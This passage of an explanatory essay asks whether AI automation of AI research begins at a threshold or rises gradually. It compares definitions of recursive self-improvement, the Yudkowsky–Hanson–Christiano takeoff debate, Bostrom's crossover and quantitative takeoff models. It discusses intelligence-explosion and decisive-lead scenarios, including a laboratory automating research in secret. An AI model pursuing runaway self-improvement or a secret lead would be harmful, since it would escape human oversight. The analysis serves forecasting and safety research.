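# Does AI automation of AI research begin at a threshold or build up gradually?

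## What the feedback loop is, and what its onset can mean

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems: finding ideas, writing code, gathering data, running experiments, training models and testing them. For most of the field's history people did all of this work, with ordinary software as their tool. AI systems now do part of it. At the companies that build the leading models they write most of the code, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

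A better AI system can speed up the research that leads to its successor, and the successor can speed up research further. The mathematician Irving John Good described such a feedback loop in 1965. He wrote that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Present systems, unlike the machine Good imagined, do some research tasks well and others badly. It is therefore an open question whether the feedback begins at some point, such as the day machines can do all of the research, or has been building up since they began to do some of it. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "begins" to refer to at least four different events.

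### The research process and its inputs

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude's developer Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

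This work uses people, data and computing power, or "compute". Laboratories use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the large run that produces a model for release. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test whether an idea works. Inference compute runs existing models, including AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer and complete tasks that take many steps. The data include text from the internet, demonstrations by human experts, and problems with checkable answers that models are trained to solve.

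Experiments use a large share of AI laboratories' compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for training that did not directly shape a released product. They found no public figures for what laboratories spend on running AI agents as researchers. That spending was probably small until coding agents arrived, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

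These inputs produce better methods, which are usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, or how little training computation a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### One improvement, followed round the loop

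Suppose an AI agent at some laboratory proposes a new order for presenting training data. The agent, which runs on inference compute, uses experimental compute to train twenty small models, half of them with the change. The change works, so a researcher checks the result and adopts it for the next large training run, where the model reaches a given capability with 10% less computation. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore risen by 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). The laboratory still has all its chips, so it uses the saved computation for more training and gets a more capable model. It then uses this model as its next research agent, and the next improvement comes sooner.

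The last step closes the loop. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, argues that improvement is recursive only if a gain strengthens the capacity to produce later gains, so repeated optimisation is not enough. An agent could make a hundred successive speedups to the same training code without closing the loop if the resulting models were no better at research.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which greater algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up further efficiency gains. They also include a direct effect of past discoveries on future ones. A discovery can make others possible, but it also leaves fewer easy ones to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the second effect has been stronger, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort. There are also wider feedback loops, in which better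 AI brings in revenue that pays for chips and data, and AI helps to design the chips. These loops are slower because, as Chan and colleagues observe, new hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

Economists express the strength of each link in a circuit as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If 1% more research staff raised the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.5%, the elasticity would be 0.5, and doubling the staff would raise the rate by about 41%. Multiplying the elasticities around the circuit, and allowing for diminishing returns, gives the loop strength, G, which is the percentage gain in AI that one round produces for each 1% gain put in. If G is 0.5, a 10% gain leads to a further 5%, then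 2.5%, and the gains shrink each round and total roughly 20%. If G is 1.2, the same 10% leads to 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains keep growing each round.

All this requires measuring capability numerically, which is hard. Two measures are in common use, and Cunningham and colleagues regard both as flawed. One is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, which means that it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours.

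The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues treat every point as the same proportional step in capability, since points are not percentages, and ask how much more research gets done for each extra point.

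### Four events that people call the onset

The earliest candidate for the onset is the moment when AI first contributes to AI research at all, which is nearly impossible to date. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, pointed out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that computer systems have been refining their own performance in response to feedback for decades. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as any case where a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and remark that most technologies arguably qualify. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips.

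A later candidate is the point at which AI contributes as much as the human staff. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, calls this parity and says it is reached when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farming depends heavily on machinery but is nowhere near parity, because yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, in Cotra's estimate, but by 100% without people. Even at parity, people would probably still be better at many important subtasks.

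Full automation comes when AI can do every AI research task at least as well as human researchers, at no higher cost. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar definition but call it "automatability", because slow adoption or regulation might lead a laboratory to keep human researchers it no longer needs. Under Cotra's looser working definition, full automation comes when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a cut-off she describes as pretty arbitrary. A forecast of "full automation" can move by years depending on which definition the forecaster uses.

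The remaining candidate is the point at which G passes one. Beyond it, AI progress keeps speeding itself up even if outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, do not grow. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation would not necessarily lead to it, though Good assumed it would follow once machines could do the designing. Even when people are no longer needed, improvements may become harder to find faster than the automated researchers become better at finding them, or experiments may run short of compute.

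These events can happen far apart, as in a hypothetical laboratory that has a fixed staff of 1,000 and buys more chips every year. In the table, one unit of progress is what the staff would have achieved that year without AI, so the laboratory reaches parity when its AI systems alone would achieve more than one unit.

| Year | Progress with staff and AI | Progress with AI alone | Loop strength G | What has happened by then |
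|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.02 | AI completes lines of code |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | AI alone could just keep research going |
| 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Parity |
| 8 | 7 | 5.6 | 0.7 | Dismissing the staff would cost 20% of progress |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | Full automation |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 1.1 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Self-sustaining acceleration comes eleven years after the first contribution, and whether the onset is a threshold or gradual depends on the stage. The first contribution is so gradual that it has no date. A historian of the laboratory could argue that it was some tuning script written years before the table starts. Parity occurs at a definite point between year 4 and year 6, but nobody in the laboratory would notice it, because two smoothly rising quantities cross and the pace of research is much the same the week after as the week before.

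Whether full automation produces a visible jump depends on which task is automated last. If the staff in year 8 still decided which experimental results deserved a full-scale training run, and everything else had to wait for those decisions, automating them would produce a jump. If the last human task were writing up results for the archive, automating it would change nothing.

The laboratory's behavior crosses a real threshold when G passes 1. If it had stopped buying chips in year 9, its progress would have begun to slow, but if it stops in year 12, its progress will keep speeding up. However, G took three years to climb from 0.8 to 1.1, and at 1.01 the acceleration would be too faint to measure, so people might not be able to tell which day the threshold was crossed.

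The last two rows can also occur in either order. Self-sustaining acceleration, as defined here, requires the human staff to stop growing but not to leave. In a laboratory with cheap and plentiful experiments, G might pass one in year 8 while people still make some of the decisions.

### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

Public discussion mostly uses one name for all these events, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a note published by METR in July 2026, two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper distinguished several uses of the term. They wrote that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Anthropic's authors reserve it for fully autonomous improvement, and the researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential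 growth. These three uses match the first contribution, full automation and G above one, respectively, but none matches parity.

Loose use of the term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead readers. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and described this as "a process known as recursive self-improvement". A month later Anthropic used the same term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Someone who read both could conclude that the company had changed its mind, when only the definition had changed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the laboratories compounds (quoted in Cunningham (2026),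 *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), whose survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* covers 1,250 papers, complain that the technical literature's vocabulary also conflates fundamentally different ambitions.

"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations. Chan and colleagues use it for something that could happen in the world, AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, though they admit that it still lacks a precise test. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for such an explosion when it is driven by software. It is not obviously sufficient, since a loop only just above one might take a long time to build up speed, or might drop back below one first.

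### What data from before full automation can show

All existing measurements come from laboratories where people still do part of the research. If the feedback grows with the share of work that AI performs, these measurements already reflect a weak version of the loop, and researchers can estimate its links now, watch them strengthen and project when G might exceed one. Cunningham and colleagues take this approach, using the historical record of human research effort to calibrate the effect of AI effort. This assumes that people, AI systems and experimental compute combine into a single quantity that affects progress in the same way whatever its mix.

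If the loop instead closes only when AI automates the last human task, current data describe a different process from the one that would follow. The measured links could stay weak until shortly before they became strong, so a steady trend would not show that the loop is far from closing.

Even on the gradual view, the historical record needs careful interpretation. The elasticities change over time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues add that existing estimates of how well research effort pays off come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate the contribution of better ideas by including gains that more chips made possible. Economists have mostly checked the underlying models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates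 at issue here.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports on an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which published it in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. If it is right, partial automation already has a large effect, which counts against the idea that nothing happens until the last task is automated. The estimate does not show whether G has passed one. Showing that would require progress to keep accelerating while staff and compute stayed constant, but total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023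 and 2025. Companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips to run this test, so researchers have to estimate each link of the loop separately.

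## The case for a threshold and the case for a steady rise

People were arguing about how the automation of AI research would begin decades before anyone measured it. For most of that time, AI systems did too little research for anyone to measure their contribution, so people reasoned from apes, nuclear reactors, compilers and the growth of the world economy. They usually argued about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest influence to abilities far beyond people's, and treated AI research as one part of it. Current forecasts still rely on their assumptions, and some count from full automation while others count from the automation of a much smaller share of tasks.

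### Good's definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good defined such a machine as one that outperforms people at every intellectual activity, which makes the threshold part of the definition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the process has to repeat, a step Good left implicit. The second machine must be better than the first at AI research in particular, or it will not build a better third.

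A machine that beats people at nine design tasks out of ten falls outside Good's definition, so his argument gives no basis for predicting what happens while AI does only part of the work. In a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. If so, a person with a computer should already design better computers than a person without one, and the feedback should start with the first useful calculation. In a sense it did, since engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to explain why that feedback did not lead to runaway improvement.

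### Why earlier feedback did not compound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered an explanation in a series of 2008 blog posts. One of his examples was the optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into fast-running machine instructions. A programmer can run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same source produces nothing new, because it applies the same optimisations.

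Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer. It used rules of thumb, some of which generated new ones, but it eventually stopped improving. Yudkowsky also discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped that better tools would help his team build better tools. Yudkowsky thought this process relied mostly on human brains, which the tools did not improve.

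He illustrated the difference with chip designers. Suppose that designers take 18 months to double the speed of a chip, and that they themselves run as programs on the chips they design. The next doubling still takes 18 months of thought, but on chips twice as fast they finish it in nine calendar months, and the one after in four and a half. The whole series of doublings, including the first, would fit into three years. The example leaves out factories and assumes that each doubling needs no more thought than the last. Even so, it shows how a mind that is improved by its own products differs from one that improves its products but stays the same, even though the two look alike from outside.

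Yudkowsky concluded that once a system's output improves the system itself, the process will probably either peter out or explode. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would need returns that diminish at just the right rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he restated the issue as one of returns on reinvestment, or how much additional cognitive ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Part of his evidence was that natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains over millions of years, which he took as a sign that the returns to better brains had not fallen steeply.

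Yudkowsky's best-known comparison is between AI self-improvement and a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each neutron produces an average of k further neutrons, where k corresponds to the loop strength G in AI. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if it is above one. When Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago went critical in December 1942, k was only about 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled roughly every two minutes. In 2021 Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue against the idea that mediocre self-improvement must lead smoothly to great self-improvement. He wrote that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

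That gap depends on how many rounds go by. After 100 rounds, an initial gain has shrunk to 90% of its size at 0.999 and grown to 111% at 1.001. The difference becomes large only over thousands of rounds. After 10,000, one is about 500 million times the other. Fermi's pile went through 10,000 generations of neutrons in under 20 minutes. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that a round of AI research takes about three months when it includes training a new leading model. At that rate, 100 rounds would take 25 years. Yudkowsky could answer that G might climb well past one soon after reaching it, or that AI might shorten the rounds, and both are possible. But crossing one does not by itself produce a sudden change in AI as it does in a reactor.

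A feedback loop can strengthen gradually for a long time before it reaches a threshold, and measurements along the way can show how close it is. The Chicago physicists measured their nuclear pile as they added each layer, and worked out in advance which layer would make it critical.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, objected to the explanation on different grounds. He imagined a company that plans to overtake the rest of the world by building tools that improve one another. Many real firms and inventors, including Engelbart, have had some version of this plan, and none has overtaken the world. Hanson argued that this is because progress consists mostly of many small innovations, spread across many organisations that sell to and copy from each other. If AI is like that, no single insight starts the feedback, and no laboratory gets far ahead on its own.

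Yudkowsky replied that a modest change in design can open many fields at once. Chimpanzee and human brains are built on much the same plan, but only humans went on to do physics and chemistry. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go without any record of human games. It played better than programs that had drawn on centuries of human knowledge of the game. This is good evidence against Hanson's claim that such knowledge would be a barrier. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, because a Go program can play itself millions of times under exact rules, whereas a research idea has to be tried in experiments that use up computing power. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign itself. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, people developed the better method behind its speed, so it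 is an example of rapid progress without the feedback loop.

### Who does most of the improving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), put the threshold at a different place. He described the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, the wider world and the system itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

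Suppose people supply 100 units of effort every year, while the system supplies 25 in the first year and doubles its contribution each year after that. Total effort over five years is then 125, 150, 200, 300 and 500. The system's contribution equals the people's in the third year, which is the crossover. Total effort grows by 33% in the year before the crossover and by 50% in the year after, so there is no sudden jump. After the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, and the total's growth rate gets closer to the system's own. Whether progress also speeds up depends on recalcitrance, because if effort doubles while the problem becomes twice as hard, the pace stays the same.

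The crossover is therefore close to what Cotra calls parity, and well short of full automation. Bostrom still thought a fast takeoff, lasting minutes or days, was a serious possibility, but he relied on further assumptions, mainly that recalcitrance might be low around the human level.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start later still, with a system that can take over every task in AI R&D, and ask what would happen if computing power stayed fixed from then on. They note that some analysts regard such a system as a "critical threshold". They themselves expect much faster progress once it exists because, soon after building it, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly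 ideas get harder to find.

A natural objection is that starting the analysis at full automation skips the years in which AI does a fifth or a half of the work. Much of the extra labour may already be in use by the time the last task is automated. Eth and Davidson do not deny this. They say that their analysis does not require a sudden jump in capability, and that systems short of full automation may already have changed the world in ways that invalidate the prediction. Ord explains that modellers still like this starting point because it keeps the equations simple. If AI supplies all the labour, research labour equals computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so a more efficient AI enlarges its own workforce in proportion. The equations are a little more complicated when people still do some of the work, but modellers can include both kinds of labour and let the AI share rise over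 time. They start at full automation for convenience, so the choice is not evidence that the feedback starts there.

### Slightly worse systems come first

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote the standard case for a steady rise in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a four-year doubling would be far faster than anyone has experienced.

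Christiano argued that before anyone builds a very capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that people will use it because it is nearly as valuable. Investors have a reason to pay for the earlier system, because if one that could take over the world is worth a given sum, half that sum would have been well spent six months earlier on one that could only transform the world. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, arguing that systems that are mediocre at this will come before systems that are great at it.

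In 2021 Yudkowsky disputed the essay's step from "slightly worse" to "nearly as valuable". He argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the ideas but have far less than 95% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes did not fly 80% as well. An hour before the Chicago pile became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. Christiano answered that surprises of this kind happen where few people are trying, because a small team can leap ahead in a neglected field. He argued that by the time AI can do most research, it will be an industry with trillions of dollars of past investment, in which dozens of groups have already taken the easy steps.

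Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what chimpanzees show. Christiano argued that evolution never selected apes for usefulness in technology, so their uselessness tells us little about what engineers would get from an AI of similar sophistication. Engineers want useful systems and will sacrifice other qualities to get general ability early, even in a weak form. Yudkowsky accepted that it might arrive this way, but said the human case still proves that some small design changes open many fields at once, and that nothing guarantees AI developers will find them only after years of profiting from weaker systems. He is right that this is possible, but the chimpanzee comparison doesn't show how likely such a step is, or how much of AI research machines would already be doing when it came.

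In the same year, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over timing. Christiano proposed comparing the speed of AI-driven improvement with that of human-driven improvement. He argued that AI-driven improvement grows faster, so it will overtake human-driven improvement when the two are about equally fast. If human researchers double the usefulness of AI systems in about a year, the AI-driven doubling will also take about a year at that point. He asked why AI should lag behind people until the moment it can double its abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that the speeds could be compared at all, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a fixed task requires. Yudkowsky agreed that someone could measure this, but doubted that it mattered for anything important.

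Christiano's comparison assumes that the two kinds of work add together. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper set the pace, Christiano agreed that AI might then never double the overall speed of research, and that he would have been wrong. He also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI in research, or could not, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day began. A laboratory that kept capable agents away from its code for two years and then let them in would see such a jump.

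Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how the process ends. In the essay, Christiano expects that by the time people leave AI research, they will be adding only modestly to its output, so their departure will not remove a major obstacle. Yudkowsky answered that this was not how horses left road transport or how people left the top level of Go. Which of them is right depends on how much the slowest remaining task holds up the rest, which has to be measured rather than inferred from analogies.

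The threshold camp has since changed its argument. In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote that the two of them had probably conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds. He now put more weight on whatever step separated humans from chimpanzees, and observed that self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a large, opaque neural network. The step he emphasized is a threshold in general ability, which AI could cross without the feedback loop. Evidence that AI assistance speeds up research gradually would therefore count against the 2008 argument but barely affect Soares's position.

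Soares was replying to Christiano, who thought the loop strength would rise above one well before takeoff, while AI progress was accelerating but still slow relative to human abilities. If Christiano is right, self-sustaining acceleration could begin while human researchers still drive most of the progress.

### Putting a length on the transition

Two later models focus on how long the changeover takes rather than when feedback begins. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. The report weights tasks by how much people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that an organisation could complete them within a year if it prioritised them. There must also be enough computing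 power to replace all the workers who do those tasks.

Davidson first estimated how much more "effective compute" the second kind of AI would need for its training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency counts as much as doubling the number of chips. His best guess, in the abstract that Open Philanthropy published, was 10,000 times as much. He then simulated how quickly rising investment and partly automated research would produce that increase. His central estimate was about three years.

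The result depended heavily on how much computation full automation of cognitive work was assumed to need. Davidson's median was 10^36 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) with the algorithms of 2020. In his summary of the work, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he reports that with a median of 10^31 he would have put about 40% on a takeoff of under a year and about 70% on one of under three years. These numbers date from 2023 and have held up less well than the method used to derive them.

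The model explains Christiano's claim, which many readers found odd, that a slow takeoff means faster progress. Suppose the training requirement for full automation is fixed. The more weaker systems help with research, the earlier full automation arrives and the longer the takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky had objected that nobody knows the requirement in advance, and that people who expect a slow takeoff generally also expect a later one. That is a fair description of what people believe, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which changes only the usefulness of weak systems.

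The 20% mark is a poor measure of AI research, though, because Davidson weights tasks by wages across the whole economy, and AI researchers earn a tiny share of those. Automating every task in an AI lab would alone hardly move the figure.

Forethought's note on suddenness avoids the problem by looking at research output directly. It compares the elasticity of AI progress to human labour with its elasticity to AI labour. The transition begins when the AI elasticity first exceeds a tenth of the human one, and it ends at nine tenths. If the human elasticity were 0.5, the transition would run from an AI elasticity of 0.05 to one of 0.45. Read literally, this end point comes just before people and AI are equally valuable at the margin, although the note also describes AI as doing almost all of the work by then. Forethought calls the exact cut-offs arbitrary.

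Under this definition, researchers could in principle date the onset, but the onset need not involve a jump. Forethought thinks the transition could take anything from months to decades, and that the pace of progress could double or rise a hundredfold during it. It expects the transition to be quickest in software. Software tasks are less varied than those in chip-making and are all done on a computer, and the companies that want to automate them already have the data and experts. The transition still wouldn't be instantaneous, because training takes time and tasks would be automated one after another.

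### Does a weaker system have to be useful?

The case for a steady rise requires weaker AI systems to speed up research by an amount that grows roughly with their ability. Hardly anyone disputes that weaker systems exist, but their existence alone doesn't show that automation builds up gradually.

On a single task, an AI agent can improve a great deal before it saves any time. Suppose a researcher can write a piece of experimental code in four hours. An agent writes it almost instantly, but she needs an hour to check the result, and if it is wrong she writes the code herself. With an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, she needs 4.2 hours on average, so she is better off without it. She breaks even at 25%, needs three hours at 50%, and needs an hour and 24 minutes at 90%. An improvement from 2% to 20% therefore saves her no time, because both rates are below the break-even point. Yudkowsky's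 prototypes that do not fly are systems in this range.

But AI research consists of many tasks, and delegating them to an agent becomes worthwhile at different success rates. Code is worth delegating even to a poor agent if a test suite can check it in seconds. Deciding which experiment should get a month of a laboratory's computing power requires a better agent, because checking the decision may take as much work as making it. Across hundreds of tasks, these small thresholds add up to a nearly smooth rise. The rise would be steep if one new model supplied a missing skill that many tasks need, such as noticing one's own mistakes.

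The record so far fits this account. Ord lists early cases of partial automation: AI that found better ways of training neural networks in 2016, and AI that found a faster way of multiplying matrices in 2022. Both contributed to AI research without visibly changing its overall pace. The next stage came in programming. In 2021, soon after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code, Yudkowsky cited it as a system that had suddenly appeared at a high level when the next best assistant was useless. Christiano said that Codex was not yet useful either. He expected a series of gradually less bad assistants that would speed up coding "very significantly" well before anything more dramatic. Five years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, after a series of models that were each somewhat better than the last.

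Christiano's forecast has done well on the order of events, but it has done so in coding, where results are easiest to check and where one would expect it to do well. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky readily granted that there would be precursors, such as primitive systems able to write simple games, but he denied that they tell us much about the last step. Experience with code cannot settle whether he is right about the choice of research directions, where a wrong answer may take months to show.

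### Gradual change can still be quick

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "slow". Progress is smooth if no step is much larger than the steps before it, however long the steps take. Hanson, for example, argued for many small innovations, but he also thought that the world economy might come to double every few weeks once computers could run copies of human minds.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that if AI progress accelerates smoothly from a small base, AI may have no great effect on the economy until shortly before it dominates it, so slow technical change shows up as a sudden change in growth. A reply printed with the post works out when this happens, assuming that AI can stand in for people everywhere, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles in a single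 year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1, so the total roughly doubled over those four years, or somewhat more than doubled if human output was growing too. This just meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grew fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was 33, and the total would have grown by only a third in the four years before. The condition would not be met, even though AI output grew just as smoothly.

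The same calculation works for research. If AI labour simply adds to human labour, Forethought's transition from one tenth to nine tenths requires AI labour to grow ninefold relative to the human staff. That would take more than five years at 50% growth a year, two years if AI labour tripled every year, and less than a year if it grew tenfold every year. At the fastest of these rates, a laboratory could accurately describe the change as gradual even though its annual plan was out of date before the year ended. Bottlenecks between tasks would lengthen all three times.

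Economic history gives some support to the expectation that growth will not skip stages. Davidson found that each of the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before, and that no doubling since has been even twice as fast as its predecessor. The ratio between successive doubling times may have exceeded four only around the invention of agriculture, and growth would need a ratio of about four to go straight from a doubling in more than four years to a doubling in one. Davidson still put more than 20% on a ratio above eight during the transition to advanced AI, and Christiano himself later put about 30% on a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. This handful of doublings is a weak basis for a forecast, and it describes output, which can lag far behind capability. Regulation or a shortage of machinery might delay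 AI's economic effects for decades after a rapid advance in the laboratory, and might also hold the effects back until they all arrive at once.

### What each view leads one to expect before full automation

The views differ most in what they predict for the years when people still do part of the research.

| View | AI research in those years | The world outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | People set the pace until near the end; the last stretch from mediocre to great self-improvement takes a month or less | Output stays on trend until a sudden break |
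| Hanson | Many small gains, which other firms soon share | No single laboratory pulls far ahead |
| Christiano | AI doubles the pace of research, then doubles it again in perhaps half a year, then in three months | AI already earns very large sums elsewhere |
| Davidson (2023) | Research speeds up as AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Growth of world output climbs from 5% a year towards 20% |

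The table omits Good's argument and Eth and Davidson's because both start at the point where the table ends. Eth and Davidson do recommend watching for early signs before full automation, so they presumably expect some.

Christiano made the most specific forecast, writing in 2022 that when AI has doubled the pace of AI R&D, technically similar systems should be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median estimate of about a trillion. If the pace doubled while AI produced little value elsewhere, that would count heavily against his view. Yudkowsky's view is harder to disprove because it allows for any amount of useful AI before the threshold. It would be much weaker if research had gone several times faster for years, mainly because of AI, without runaway acceleration. METR estimates that the pace of benchmark gains at Anthropic doubled,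 with AI responsible for most of the increase. That is more than one would expect if people alone still set the pace, but the estimate covers only one year at one company.

If a laboratory automated its research in secret and left its rivals years behind, that would be hard to reconcile with Hanson's and Christiano's views but consistent with Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Bostrom thought that a project with a fast enough takeoff could gain a decisive lead over all others. None of the four predicted in any detail how AI would come to share the work with people, task by task. The rate at which AI takes over the harder tasks would now distinguish their views.

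## From research tool to autonomous research labour

An AI system can add to a laboratory's research as a tool or as labour. A tool multiplies what each researcher gets done. If it makes 100 researchers 1.5 times as productive, they do the work of 150, and the laboratory can double that output only by hiring another 100 people or getting a better tool. AI labour adds workers, because an agent completes a delegated task while the researcher does something else. Output on delegated tasks therefore grows with the number of agents, which depends on inference compute.

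The distinction matters for the feedback loop because a laboratory that uses AI as labour gains workers whenever its models become cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that a laboratory could eventually have 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day because models wrote about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

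OpenAI does not have these workers now. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than present systems. OpenAI would also have to divert much of its computing power from customers, since Epoch AI estimates that the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and running its products in 2025.

### From finishing a line to running a team

AI assistants began by completing lines of code. The programmer reads each suggestion as she types and accepts or rejects it, so the assistant never does more than she can watch. With a chatbot, she asks for a whole function and copies the answer into her editor. A supervised agent edits the files and runs the code itself while she follows along and corrects it. Once she trusts the agent enough to delegate a task, she writes a goal, leaves, and reads the result hours later. In the latest stage, she runs several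 agents at once, some of which start further agents.

At each stage she gets more work done for each minute of her attention. Suppose she needs ten minutes to describe a six-hour task and twenty to check the result. In an eight-hour day she can hand out and check 16 such tasks, or 96 hours of work.

Records from Anthropic suggest that the later stages made most of the difference. The number of lines of code each engineer added to the company's codebase stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even though chatbots arrived in 2023. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity, so the record is a better guide to when the changes happened than to how large they were. OpenAI also moved from chatbots to agents. Nearly 98% of its employees use its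 coding agent, Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to company figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*.

### What 1,000 agents add to 100 researchers

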